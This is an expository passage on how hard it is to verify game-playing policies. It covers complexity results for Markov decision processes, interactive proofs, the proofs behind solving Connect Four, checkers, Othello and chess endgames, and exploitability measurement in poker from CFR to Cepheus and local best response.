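The standard model for tasks with chance in place of an opponent is the Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions and the probabilities of each next state. The icy ramp was a small example. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is P-complete. A computer can therefore find an optimal policy in polynomial time if the input lists the states, but using many processors at once probably wouldn't make the search dramatically faster.

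In *Complexity of Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (2000), Martin Mundhenk and colleagues studied how hard it is to evaluate a given policy when circuits describe the task. If the task lasts a polynomial number of steps, deciding whether the policy's expected reward exceeds a threshold is complete for PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possible sequences of coin flips lead to success. This is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP, because a single sequence can change the answer. If the task lasts exponentially many steps, the evaluation is PSPACE-complete.

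An approximate answer takes much less computation. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, about 26,500 independent runs are enough to estimate a policy's expected reward to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, no matter how many states the task has. A failure that occurs in one of 2^100 equally likely runs will almost certainly not show up in such a sample, but it barely affects the expected reward.

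Hidden information makes finding an optimal policy harder, because a good action can depend on everything the player has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are 2^100 possible histories after 100 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the player sees only part of the state and the number of steps is limited. They also gave evidence that no efficient program can carry out an optimal policy in general, even with unlimited computation beforehand.

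Daniel Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, considered two or more players who share a goal but must each act on their own observations. Deciding whether they can reach a given expected reward is complete for NEXP, which is like NP except that certificates can be exponentially long. Here the certificate is a set of policies that lists an action for every history. As with chess, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time method without relying on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. *Constraint Logic* goes further for team games, showing that a game with three players and a limited amount of shared and hidden state can simulate any computation that is guaranteed to finish.

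Without a time limit, hidden information can make the problem undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. Confirming and refuting differ even more here. If a policy above the threshold exists, a computer will eventually find one by trying longer and longer plans. If there were also a computer-checkable proof whenever no such policy exists, a computer could search for a plan and a proof at the same time, and one search would always succeed. Madani and colleagues ruled out such an algorithm, so in some tasks no policy exceeds the threshold, but no computer-checkable proof establishes this.

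Discounting avoids this problem when an approximate answer is enough. If each reward is between 0 and 1, rewards after the first H steps add at most g^H/(1−g) to the total value, where g is the discount factor. A computer can therefore approximate the optimal value to any desired accuracy by planning a finite number of steps ahead, although the number of histories can still make this impractical.

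### Growing boards and worst cases

The theorems about chess concern boards of every size, but people play on one with 64 squares. In principle, a table of all positions on that board would answer any question about it in a fixed number of steps. Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005) makes the same point about ordinary checkers. The theorems exclude an efficient rule that works on every board, as Bouton's rule does for every set of Nim piles, but they leave open whether a short rule works on the 8 × 8 board.

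Theorists can sometimes prove that a problem is hard at a specific size. Fortnow describes one such proof, by Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, for a formal language of statements about whole numbers. Any circuit that determines whether 616-character statements in this language are true needs more than 10^123 gates. Stockmeyer calculated that even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would fill the known universe. No comparable bound exists for 8 × 8 chess, so it is still a conjecture that ordinary chess has no short solution.

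The other common objection is that the theorems describe worst cases. The positions in Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof would never come up in a sensible game. Satisfiability solvers handle many large practical problems even though satisfiability is NP-complete. A particular policy might likewise be much easier to check than the worst policy of the same size.

This is a good reason to attempt the check, but it doesn't let us predict whether the attempt will succeed. Nothing in ordinary training makes a policy easy to check. A policy that is safe in typical lines of play may still fail against an opponent who is looking for an exception. Developers can train such an opponent to search for a refutation, but if it finds none, the coNP question of whether none exists remains open.

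### Questioning a powerful prover

In all of these results about certificates, the checker receives a written proof and reads it. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power asks random questions of an untrusted prover with unlimited power. The prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim, but may have only a tiny probability of convincing it of a false one.

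Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the claims a checker can verify this way in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, built on a method by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking the sum of an enormous number of terms.

Suppose Black makes two choices, x and y, each 0 or 1, and beats White's policy only by choosing 1 both times. The product xy is 1 if Black wins and 0 otherwise. Adding xy over all four lines of play gives the number of lines White loses, which is 1. A dishonest prover claims the number is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100.

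1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The correct answer is x × 0 + x × 1 = x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1. The prover needs them to add up to 0 and so has to send a false formula, say 0 for every x.
2. The checker picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 5. The prover's formula gives 0 there, although the true value is 5.
3. The checker asks for the formula in y when x = 5. The correct answer is 5y, but its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 5. The prover has to defend the earlier 0 and so sends another false formula, say 0 for every y.
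4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and computes xy itself. The result is 35, the prover's formula gives 0, and the checker rejects the claim.

The formulas are straight lines, and two different lines agree in at most one place. The prover therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than a 2% chance overall. A larger prime can make these chances as small as needed.

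As in Levin's game, one lie forces another until the checker can compare the last one with a fact. But here the checker only picks random numbers, whereas player S had to know which entry was false. Most of these numbers, such as x = 5, correspond to no move in the game, which makes the method much better than sampling ordinary games. With 100 two-way choices, a random game would follow a single losing line with a probability of 1 in 2^100, but when the outcomes are written as an algebraic formula, that line changes the formula's value almost everywhere.

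For a policy given as a circuit, the checker itself writes the formula, with an extra variable for each logical operation. Shamir's extension handles formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for every". A single prover can therefore convince a weak checker that a policy never loses, even in a very long game, and that a policy is optimal if games have polynomial length. One prover probably cannot prove optimality in n × n chess without a move limit. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two provers who cannot communicate with each other can establish any claim in NEXP, which includes everything in EXPTIME.

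The difficulty is finding a prover that can compute the sums it needs to answer honestly. With 100 binary choices by Black, the first sum covers 2^100 lines, and a prover with no shortcut would have to examine all of them before it could answer the checker's first question.

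## From 1988: the games that were solved and what the proofs cost

Hardness theorems about growing boards don't settle whether one particular board can feasibly be solved. Researchers have solved three popular games on their standard boards: Connect Four in 1988, checkers in 2007 and Othello in 2023. In each case, they produced a policy and a proof that it secures the value of the game. They used retrograde analysis, which works backward from finished positions, and proof search, which works forward from the start.

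### Backward from the end

Retrograde analysis turns the backward reasoning about the match game into a procedure. With counters in place of matches, a program labels each position as a win or a loss for the player to move:

1. Label 0 counters a loss.
2. From each loss, step back to every position with a move that reaches it, and label that position a win. The first pass labels 1 and 2.
3. From each win, step back and cross off the moves that lead to it. A position with all its moves crossed off is a loss. The first such position is 3.
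4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In checkers and chess, pieces can move back and forth forever, so the procedure needs one more rule: any position that still has no label when the procedure stops is a draw. Suppose that a player who faces exactly three counters may also put one back, and that endless play is a draw. The procedure still crosses off the moves from 3 to 2 and 1, but it can't cross off the move to 4, because 4 has no label yet. And 4 never gets one, because a player there can go back to 3, which has no label either. Both positions are therefore draws.

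For checkers, a program solves the positions with the fewest pieces first. Captured pieces never return, so once it has solved all positions with three pieces, it can look up the result of any capture from a position with four. The finished table is called an endgame database, or a tablebase in chess, and is a strong solution of every position it covers.

### Forward until the table takes over

Proof search needs one good move at each of one side's turns and an answer to every reply by the other. Suppose a search must determine whether the first player wins from eight counters under the original rules, and a table already covers positions with up to three. The search tries taking two, which leaves six. The opponent can then leave five or four, and in both cases the first player can leave three, which the table lists as a loss for the opponent, so the first player wins from eight. The search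 does not examine the position with seven counters or continue any line below three.

In a large game, the order in which a search examines positions matters a lot. Proof-number search chooses the next position by keeping a lower bound on how many more positions it must settle to prove each claim. If the player trying to prove a win can choose between moves that need at least 7 and 3 more positions, the bound is 3, since one winning move is enough. If the opponent has the choice, the bound is 10, since the proof has to cover both moves. The search then examines the position where the least effort could settle the original question.

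### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. James Allen published a solution in 1988, and 15 days later Victor Allis published an independent solution based on strategic knowledge of the game. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column.

Those were weak solutions. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed a table of wins, draws and losses for all 4,531,985,219,092 positions. The work took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the table takes up 89.6 GB. Of the seven opening moves, one wins, two draw and four lose. With best play by both sides, the first player wins with the 41st disc, leaving one square empty.

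Böck's program handled positions in sets. It described each set with a binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions about the board in which different paths can share the same later questions. A single operation on the diagram can label many positions at once. Fewer than 60 million questions were enough to describe which positions can occur. The results were much less regular, so the diagrams needed over 1.1 billion questions for the 27-disc positions alone.

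A weak solution needs far fewer positions. In *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024), Hiroki Takizawa used Böck's table so that a search always tried a best move first, and counted 96 million positions, about one in 47,000 of the total. Even with this move ordering, the count is still about 45 times the square root of the total.

Takizawa proposed the semi-strong solution, a grade between weak and strong, because a player following a weak solution may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise if at least one player has played perfectly. For Connect Four, it required about 500 million positions, including those needed only for the proof.

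### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a weak solution, showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. The project had started in 1989 with Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta built to challenge the human world champion.

The backward search determined the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. The resulting database holds 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. It covers less than a ten-millionth of the game's positions, but players must capture whenever they can, so pieces disappear quickly and play soon reaches a position in the database. The group took seven years to compute the tables for up to eight pieces, and a month to repeat that computation in 2001.

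For the forward part, a manager program kept the top of the proof and sent positions to about 50 computers, which tried to connect them to the database. The stored part of the proof has about 10^7 positions, each standing for a search of roughly another 10^7, so the search covered about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of those in the game. A press release, *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), described "sifting through" 500 billion billion positions, which is the number in the whole game. Some press accounts wrongly gave 500 billion, a billion times less.

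Alpha-beta search avoided much of the work by skipping moves that cannot affect the answer. Black moves first and has seven opening moves. The group proved that one of them leads to exactly a draw. For each of the other six, the group needed to find only one reply with which White avoids losing, because that opening then can't improve on the draw Black already has. Of about 300 ways to play the first three moves, the group had to solve only 19.

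### Fallible guides, exact proofs

Chinook's evaluation of a position is only an estimate, in points, of how far one side is ahead. *Solving Checkers* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues) explained how the team used such estimates without making the finished proof depend on them. In the first opening they solved, where one ordinary piece was worth 100 points, the manager began by assuming that any side ahead by more than 125 points would win. It built a complete proof on that assumption, raised the threshold by 5 points, and extended the proof wherever the assumption no longer applied. It repeated this until the threshold exceeded the highest possible score, by which point it had replaced every assumed result with a proved one.

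The group also gave the manager a line of best play from the human literature, so that it would start in a relevant part of the game. Bad advice of either kind could waste months, but it couldn't make the finished proof wrong. Much of the work was wasted, since the final proof needed only 3.3 million of the 15.1 million positions the group had sent out for searching.

Most of the effort went into positions that experts would call hopeless for one side. The losing player can give away pieces just to delay the end, and a proof has to include a reply to each of these bad moves until play reaches the database.

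Othello raised the same difficulty on a larger scale, with around 10^28 positions. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that perfect play leads to a draw, which is again a weak solution. Discs never leave the board, so positions near the end are crowded and numerous, and the proof used a search to the end of the game instead of an endgame database.

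Takizawa had Edax, a strong Othello program, estimate the values of all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as one position. He then picked 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw. To check these estimates, his software worked down from each of the 2,587 to positions with 36 empty squares, and a modified Edax solved about 1.5 billion of these exactly. When a result differed from its estimate, the software worked out which further positions it needed to solve. The results confirmed all 2,587 estimates.

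Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years, so he ran it on a supercomputer. Much of the work was on positions where Edax already predicted a clear winner, and some of these took a long time to settle. Takizawa concluded that a solution has to include such positions.

### Checking the checkers

A computation this long gives hardware and software many chances to fail. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, reported a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash. At least once a month, a file changed while they were copying it over the network. They caught these changes by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from the data, before and after copying. They also spent about 40% of the running time checking each finished table against the rules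 and earlier tables.

These precautions didn't catch every error in the older tables. In 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently computed the tables for up to eight pieces. Comparing their tables with Chinook's exposed a few thousand wrong entries among Chinook's seven-piece positions, even though the tables containing them had passed every consistency test.

The counter game with the extra rule shows one way this can happen. Suppose 3 is labeled a loss and 4 a win. Every move from 3 leads to a position labeled a win for the opponent, and a player at 4 can leave the opponent at 3, so both labels agree with their successors even though both positions are draws. Checking each entry against its successors is therefore enough only if play can't return to an earlier position, as in tic-tac-toe.

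Storing the number of moves to the win solves this problem. If 4 were a win in n moves, 3 would have to be a loss in n − 1. But the player at 3 can go back to 4, where the win still takes n moves, so the numbers are inconsistent. To save space, Chinook's tables recorded only wins, losses and draws.

Repetition also complicated the forward search. A position sometimes counts as a draw only because it occurred earlier in the same game. If the search stores that result and reuses it when it reaches the same position through different moves, the result may be wrong. The Alberta group developed a new algorithm to prevent this.

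*Checkers Is Solved* also argues that a wrong result 40 moves into the game would almost never change the value of the starting position. This makes a stray hardware fault less worrying, because it corrupts only one entry. But a programming error can corrupt many entries in the same direction, so independent recomputation is better evidence.

Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* surveys such errors in chess and describes a stricter safeguard. An earlier experiment had translated the rules of chess, without pawns or castling, into about 60 logical definitions. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, then confirmed that tables for four pieces follow from those definitions. A game-playing program can still misread a correct table. Hurd and Haworth report that faulty file-access code made the checkers program KingsRow lose a drawn game in a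 computer world championship, which put it out of contention for the title.

*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) shows that chess on a 5 × 5 board is also a draw. Its weak solution is short enough for a person to read and check in full. Most of the work ran on ordinary laptops, using the chess program Stockfish adapted to the small board.

The proof is usually much larger than the policy it supports. For Othello on a 6 × 6 board, Takizawa's semi-strong solution needs 97 million positions to choose its moves and another 43 billion to prove that they are right. The checkers group stored only the top of its proof because the whole proof would have filled tens of terabytes. Anyone who follows a line of play past the stored part has to wait about two minutes while a program searches it again.

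### Chess from the last eight pieces

Chess tables also grow one piece at a time, but promotion complicates the work. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so the number of pieces stays the same. To solve an eight-piece ending, a program therefore needs the seven-piece tables for captures, plus every eight-piece ending that promotions can produce. For king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, there are 175 of these. Considering only promotions to a queen would cut the number to 8, but some results would be wrong.

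Chess has about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. In 2026, the free chess site Lichess released a partial eight-piece table computed with Marc Bourzutschky, a veteran endgame researcher. The table takes up 63 TiB (about 69 trillion bytes) and covers 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions, according to *Op1*, Lichess' announcement of the release.

The table contains positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand on the same file and block each other's path to promotion. They may be far apart, such as a white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7. Neither can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known result. If another pawn promotes without capturing, the opposing pair is still there, so the new position is also in the table. Because only captures lead out of the set, a program can solve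 it without analyzing the other eight-piece positions.

The restriction also makes the set small. Two pawns of opposite colours can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, and only 120 of these are opposing pairs, 15 on each of the eight files. Yet about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practice contain such a pair. Lichess suggests this is because every game starts with eight of them and at least one often survives. The table leaves out positions where one side has only a king and one pawn.

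In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov reached an ending in which only one move would draw. Analysts needed about 30 years to establish this convincingly, and a lookup in the table now confirms it. Researchers also use chess tables to count mistakes by programs that learned to play. But the tables slightly simplify the game. They ignore castling rights, and the new table includes wins that the 50-move rule would turn into draws.

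Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". At the same number of bytes per position, they would take up almost 5,000 TiB. But the same trick also works for some larger endings. In certain nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs, every capture leads to a position in the new table. Bourzutschky and Lichess have already solved the ones with no other pawns.

### Why these games gave way

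All three solved games move steadily toward an end. Connect Four and Othello fill the board, which limits them to 42 and 60 placements. Checkers loses pieces through forced captures. Chess players can decline to capture, so many pieces may stay on the board for a long time. All positions with eight pieces make up less than one in 10^28 of legal chess positions, so a forward search would have to go much further before it reached an endgame table.

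Many lines of play also lead to the same positions, an advantage that chess shares. There are about 5.8 million ways to choose columns for the first eight discs in Connect Four, but they produce only 184,275 positions. Takizawa gives figures of 10^58 possible games and 10^28 positions for Othello.

The remaining saving came from searching only the positions needed for the proof. The last column below shows the number of these positions as a power of the total number, where an exponent of 0.5 would mean the square root.

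| Game | Total positions | Positions searched for a weak solution | Power of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 9.6 × 10^7, with perfect move ordering | 0.63 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^14 | 0.68 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 0.65 |

If the same powers applied to the 4.8 × 10^44 positions of chess, a weak solution would require a search of roughly 10^28 to 10^30 positions. The imaginary computer that visits 10^18 positions a second would need between a few centuries and tens of thousands of years. This extrapolation is crude, since the three searches counted positions differently and researchers chose these games partly because they looked solvable. Chess also lacks the forced captures that led checkers games to positions in the database, so its proof could easily need a larger share of its positions.

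## From 2007: poker and the measured distance from perfect play

Poker players can't see each other's cards, whereas players of Connect Four, checkers and Othello see the whole state. This hidden information changes what perfect play looks like and makes a game harder to solve. Researchers can still measure how far a two-player poker policy is from perfect without having a perfect policy for comparison. They use exploitability, the amount a best response to the policy gains beyond the value of the game.

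### Perfect play as a mixture

In rock-paper-scissors, neither player knows the other's choice. Someone who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who expects it. The only perfect policy is to pick each option at random a third of the time.

Suppose a policy picks rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who always picks paper gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round on average. Always picking rock gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always picking scissors gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Mixing these choices averages their results, so no mix beats always picking paper, which is therefore a best response. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3.

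Hidden cards have a similar effect in Kuhn poker, a tiny game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Player 1 passes or bets one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). If player 1 passes, player 2 can pass or bet, and player 1 calls or folds if player 2 bets. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

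A player with the queen can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These two states belong to one information set, a group of states that look the same to the player who has to act. A policy must choose each action with the same probability in every state of an information set.

A bet with the jack is a bluff. If player 1 bets only with the king, player 2 can fold to every bet, and player 1 wins nothing extra with the king. If player 1 bluffs with every jack, player 2 can profit by calling with the queen. In one form of perfect play, player 1 always bets with the king and bluffs with a third of its jacks. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, it then loses the same amount on average by calling as by folding.

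The backward method used to build endgame tables doesn't work here, because the value of holding a queen when facing a bet depends on how often player 1 bluffs, which player 1 decides earlier. Because a later position has no single value, Allis's definition of a strong solution doesn't apply to poker. But John von Neumann proved in 1928 that perfect mixtures exist in finite two-player zero-sum games. They form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

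### A best-response pass

Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player can work backward again. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker always bets with the king, bluffs with the jack half the time and passes with the queen. If player 2 bets after a pass, player 1 calls with the queen and folds the jack. To find the best response, player 2 considers each of its six information sets, weights every card player 1 might hold by how often player 1 would take the observed action with it, and picks the action with the highest total payoff.

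| Player 2's card | Player 1's action | Player 1's possible cards (weight) | Best action | Weighted result in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet | King (1) | Fold | −1 |
| Jack | Pass | Queen (1) | Pass | −1 |
| Queen | Bet | King (1), jack (0.5) | Call | −1 |
| Queen | Pass | Jack (0.5) | Pass or bet | 0.5 |
| King | Bet | Jack (0.5) | Call | 1 |
| King | Pass | Queen (1), jack (0.5) | Bet | 2.5 |

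With the queen facing a bet, calling gives −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, and folding gives −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The six results add up to 1, and the six deals are equally likely, so the best response wins 1/6 of a chip per hand. When both sides play perfectly, player 2 wins 1/18 of a chip per hand, so player 1's policy has an exploitability of 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9.

The value of the game is usually unknown for larger forms of poker. But players normally swap seats after each hand, so over two hands the advantage of one seat cancels the disadvantage of the other. A program can therefore compute a best response to the policy in each seat and average the two results. If the average is zero, the policy is perfect.

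### Counterfactual regret minimization

In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a method for finding policies with low exploitability. A program plays both sides of the game against itself:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions in every information set.
2. For each action, it calculates how much more that action would have earned than the current mixture. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this information set if the player tried to reach it. This is the action's counterfactual regret, and the program adds it to a running total.
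3. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals for rock, paper and scissors are −2, 1 and 3, it picks paper a quarter of the time and scissors three quarters. If no total is positive, it returns to equal probabilities.
4. After many rounds, it outputs the average of the policies it has used.

A player's overall regret is how much more per round the best single policy would have earned than the player did, against the same play by the opponent. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual information sets, and that each of these is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds.

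Low regret implies low exploitability. A fixed policy earns as much against the opponent's average policy as it earns, on average, against the individual policies that were averaged. Player 1's regret is therefore what a best response earns against player 2's average policy, minus what player 1 earned. The same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. In a zero-sum game the two players' earnings cancel, so the two regrets add up to the combined winnings of the two best responses. The exploitability averaged over both seats is half that sum, so it is below 0.01 if each regret is below 0.01.

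The group tested this on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. The game has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so the group sorted similar cards into buckets and solved a simplified game with 1.65 × 10^12 states. In the simplified game, the resulting policy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. But an opponent in the real game can tell apart cards that the policy treats as the same, and nobody could yet compute how much that opponent would win.

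### What the first exact measurements revealed

A best-response pass through all of limit hold'em would have taken ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to about a day on 72 processors, without approximating the result. Four changes made the difference:

- The program walks through the game as a spectator would see it, with the bets and shared cards but no private cards. At each point it handles all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326 of them, and looks up the opponent's policy once for the whole group. The researchers estimated that this made the calculation 110 times faster.
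- When players show their cards, only the ranking of the hands matters. The program sorts the hands and keeps running totals of the weaker and stronger ones instead of comparing every pair, which is 7.7 times faster.
- Many deals differ only in their suits. Merging them makes the tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the policy also treats them alike.
- The rest splits into 24,570 parts that processors can handle separately.

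The group then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300, while Hyperborean, which had lost to Rockhopper by only about 3 per hand, had an exploitability of 135. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals aim to win at least 50. But finding the best response requires knowing the whole policy, and Johanson and colleagues thought that an opponent without this knowledge was unlikely to win as much.

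They also found that more training could make a policy worse. As the algorithm kept improving a policy in the simplified game, the policy's exploitability in the real game first fell and then slowly rose. The policy had overfitted to the simplified game, and researchers could not detect this by taking measurements within that game.

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee the highest winnings either. The program PULPO, with an exploitability of 399, won the 2010 event that rewarded total winnings against all other entrants. It accepted higher exploitability to win more from weak players. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to exploit weak opponents by studying hands it had already played. It won more from them without doing worse against opponents that played a Nash equilibrium.

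A policy that does well against an equilibrium opponent can still be easy to exploit. Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý (2025) give a simple example in *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games*. The opponent's only perfect choice pays the player 1/2 whatever the player does, but one of the player's options earns nothing against either of the opponent's other choices. That option does as well as any other against perfect play, yet its exploitability is half the range of payoffs. They also proved that choosing the best small set of opponents to prepare against is NP-hard.

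### The 2015 solution of limit hold'em

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced Cepheus, a nearly perfect policy for the full game, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging equivalent ones. This was about a thousand times as many as in any hidden-information game solved before.

Their algorithm, CFR+, goes through the entire game in every round and keeps every running total of regret at zero or above, so an action that has long done badly can return as soon as it proves useful. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days and completed 1,579 rounds, about one an hour. Compression kept the storage to 10.9 terabytes.

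A best-response calculation showed that Cepheus had a final exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The same calculation showed that Cepheus, as the dealer, wins on average at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand against any opponent, and that in the other seat it holds any dealer to at most 89.7. As in tic-tac-toe, a policy for each side determines the value of the game, here to within 2 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

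The result depends more on this measurement than on regret theory. After 1,579 rounds, the general bound from 2007 would still allow losses more than a trillion times the range of possible winnings. The usual guarantee covers only the average policy, but the group used the final policy because it was less exploitable. To test the best-response program, they ran it on small games and compared its results with independent calculations for simple policies.

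### A lifetime of play

Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved". Their standard is that a human lifetime of play could not show, with 95% confidence, that the policy isn't perfect. They imagined someone who plays the best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 61.3 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of

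5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

For a one-sided test at 95% confidence, the threshold is 1.64 times this, or about 0.00105. Cepheus loses 0.000986 per hand to a best response, just below that threshold. An opponent who exploited Cepheus perfectly for a lifetime would still have about a 6% chance of being behind.

However, the standard is weaker than it may sound. The opponent's average winnings vary around 0.000986, so in about 46% of lifetimes they would exceed 0.00105 and an observer would correctly conclude that Cepheus isn't perfect. If ten such players pooled their results, the pooled results would support that conclusion almost every time.

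The threshold also depends on how much luck the game involves. A game with ten times the standard deviation would still count as essentially solved by a policy that lost ten times as much. A serious mistake can also have little effect on the average. If a flaw costs 20 big blinds but an opponent can bring it about in only one hand in 100,000, it adds 0.2 thousandths of a big blind to the exploitability. None of this affects the measurement, so the 0.986 is more informative than the label "essentially solved".

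In an extended version of the paper with the same title, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compared the exploitability of earlier programs with their losses to Cepheus. Both figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
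| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did, but it was much more exploitable than they were. Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it fails to exploit most weaknesses. Even a match against a nearly perfect player is therefore a poor way to find a strategy's weaknesses.

### No-limit poker and lower bounds

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The version used in the annual competition has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for a best-response pass. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* explains that even Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that beat professionals at no-limit poker, computed their basic policies from samples of the game.

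Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a cheaper test, which they called local best response. It plays ordinary hands against a program whose policy it can query:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all the private hands the program could hold.
2. After each action by the program, it updates these probabilities according to how often the policy would take that action with each hand.
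3. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own hand would win if there were no further betting.
4. It makes the most profitable choice, or folds if none is profitable.

This is a legal way to play, so it can't win more on average than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

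Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual competition, including the second- and third-placed entrants of 2016. Matches among the top three that year were all decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With 97.5% confidence, each of the four programs had an exploitability above 3,180 in the same unit, more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The testing strategy beat all four even when it could only call or fold. Much of the weakness came from sorting different cards into the same bucket.

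A low score on this test doesn't mean that a policy is safe. Another program distinguished every card but planned for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. When the test used the same four actions, it lost 536 per hand, although a full best response restricted to them would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, the test won 2,403. The score also depended on when the test could bet. Against a player who always calls, whose true exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand, the test won 34 when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait until the third round of betting.

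### Exact measurements for learned players

A best-response pass has to obtain the policy's choice in every information set, so it takes a long time if the policy is slow to compute. Bowling and colleagues couldn't measure PsOpti4, a program from 2003, because it acted too slowly. If a program needed one second for each of the 1.38 × 10^13 merged information sets in limit hold'em, the pass would take about 440,000 processor-years.

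Researchers who train neural networks have therefore often measured exploitability in very small games. *StratFormer* (2026) still uses Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck and 936 information sets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that such games are a poor guide to larger ones. In a small game, a learner sees the same few situations repeatedly, whereas in a large game it must also play well in situations it has never seen. For larger games such as Stratego, developers have relied on match results, but as in rock-paper-scissors, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

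Rudolph and colleagues released programs that compute exact exploitability for five medium-sized games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The largest has 27 million information sets, and a measurement takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. They used the programs to evaluate about 7,000 training runs. In these tests, specialized methods built on ideas such as regret minimization did no better than general-purpose learning methods, which many researchers had assumed fail in games with hidden information. The comparison covers only five games, four of them quite similar, and other settings or longer training might change the ranking.

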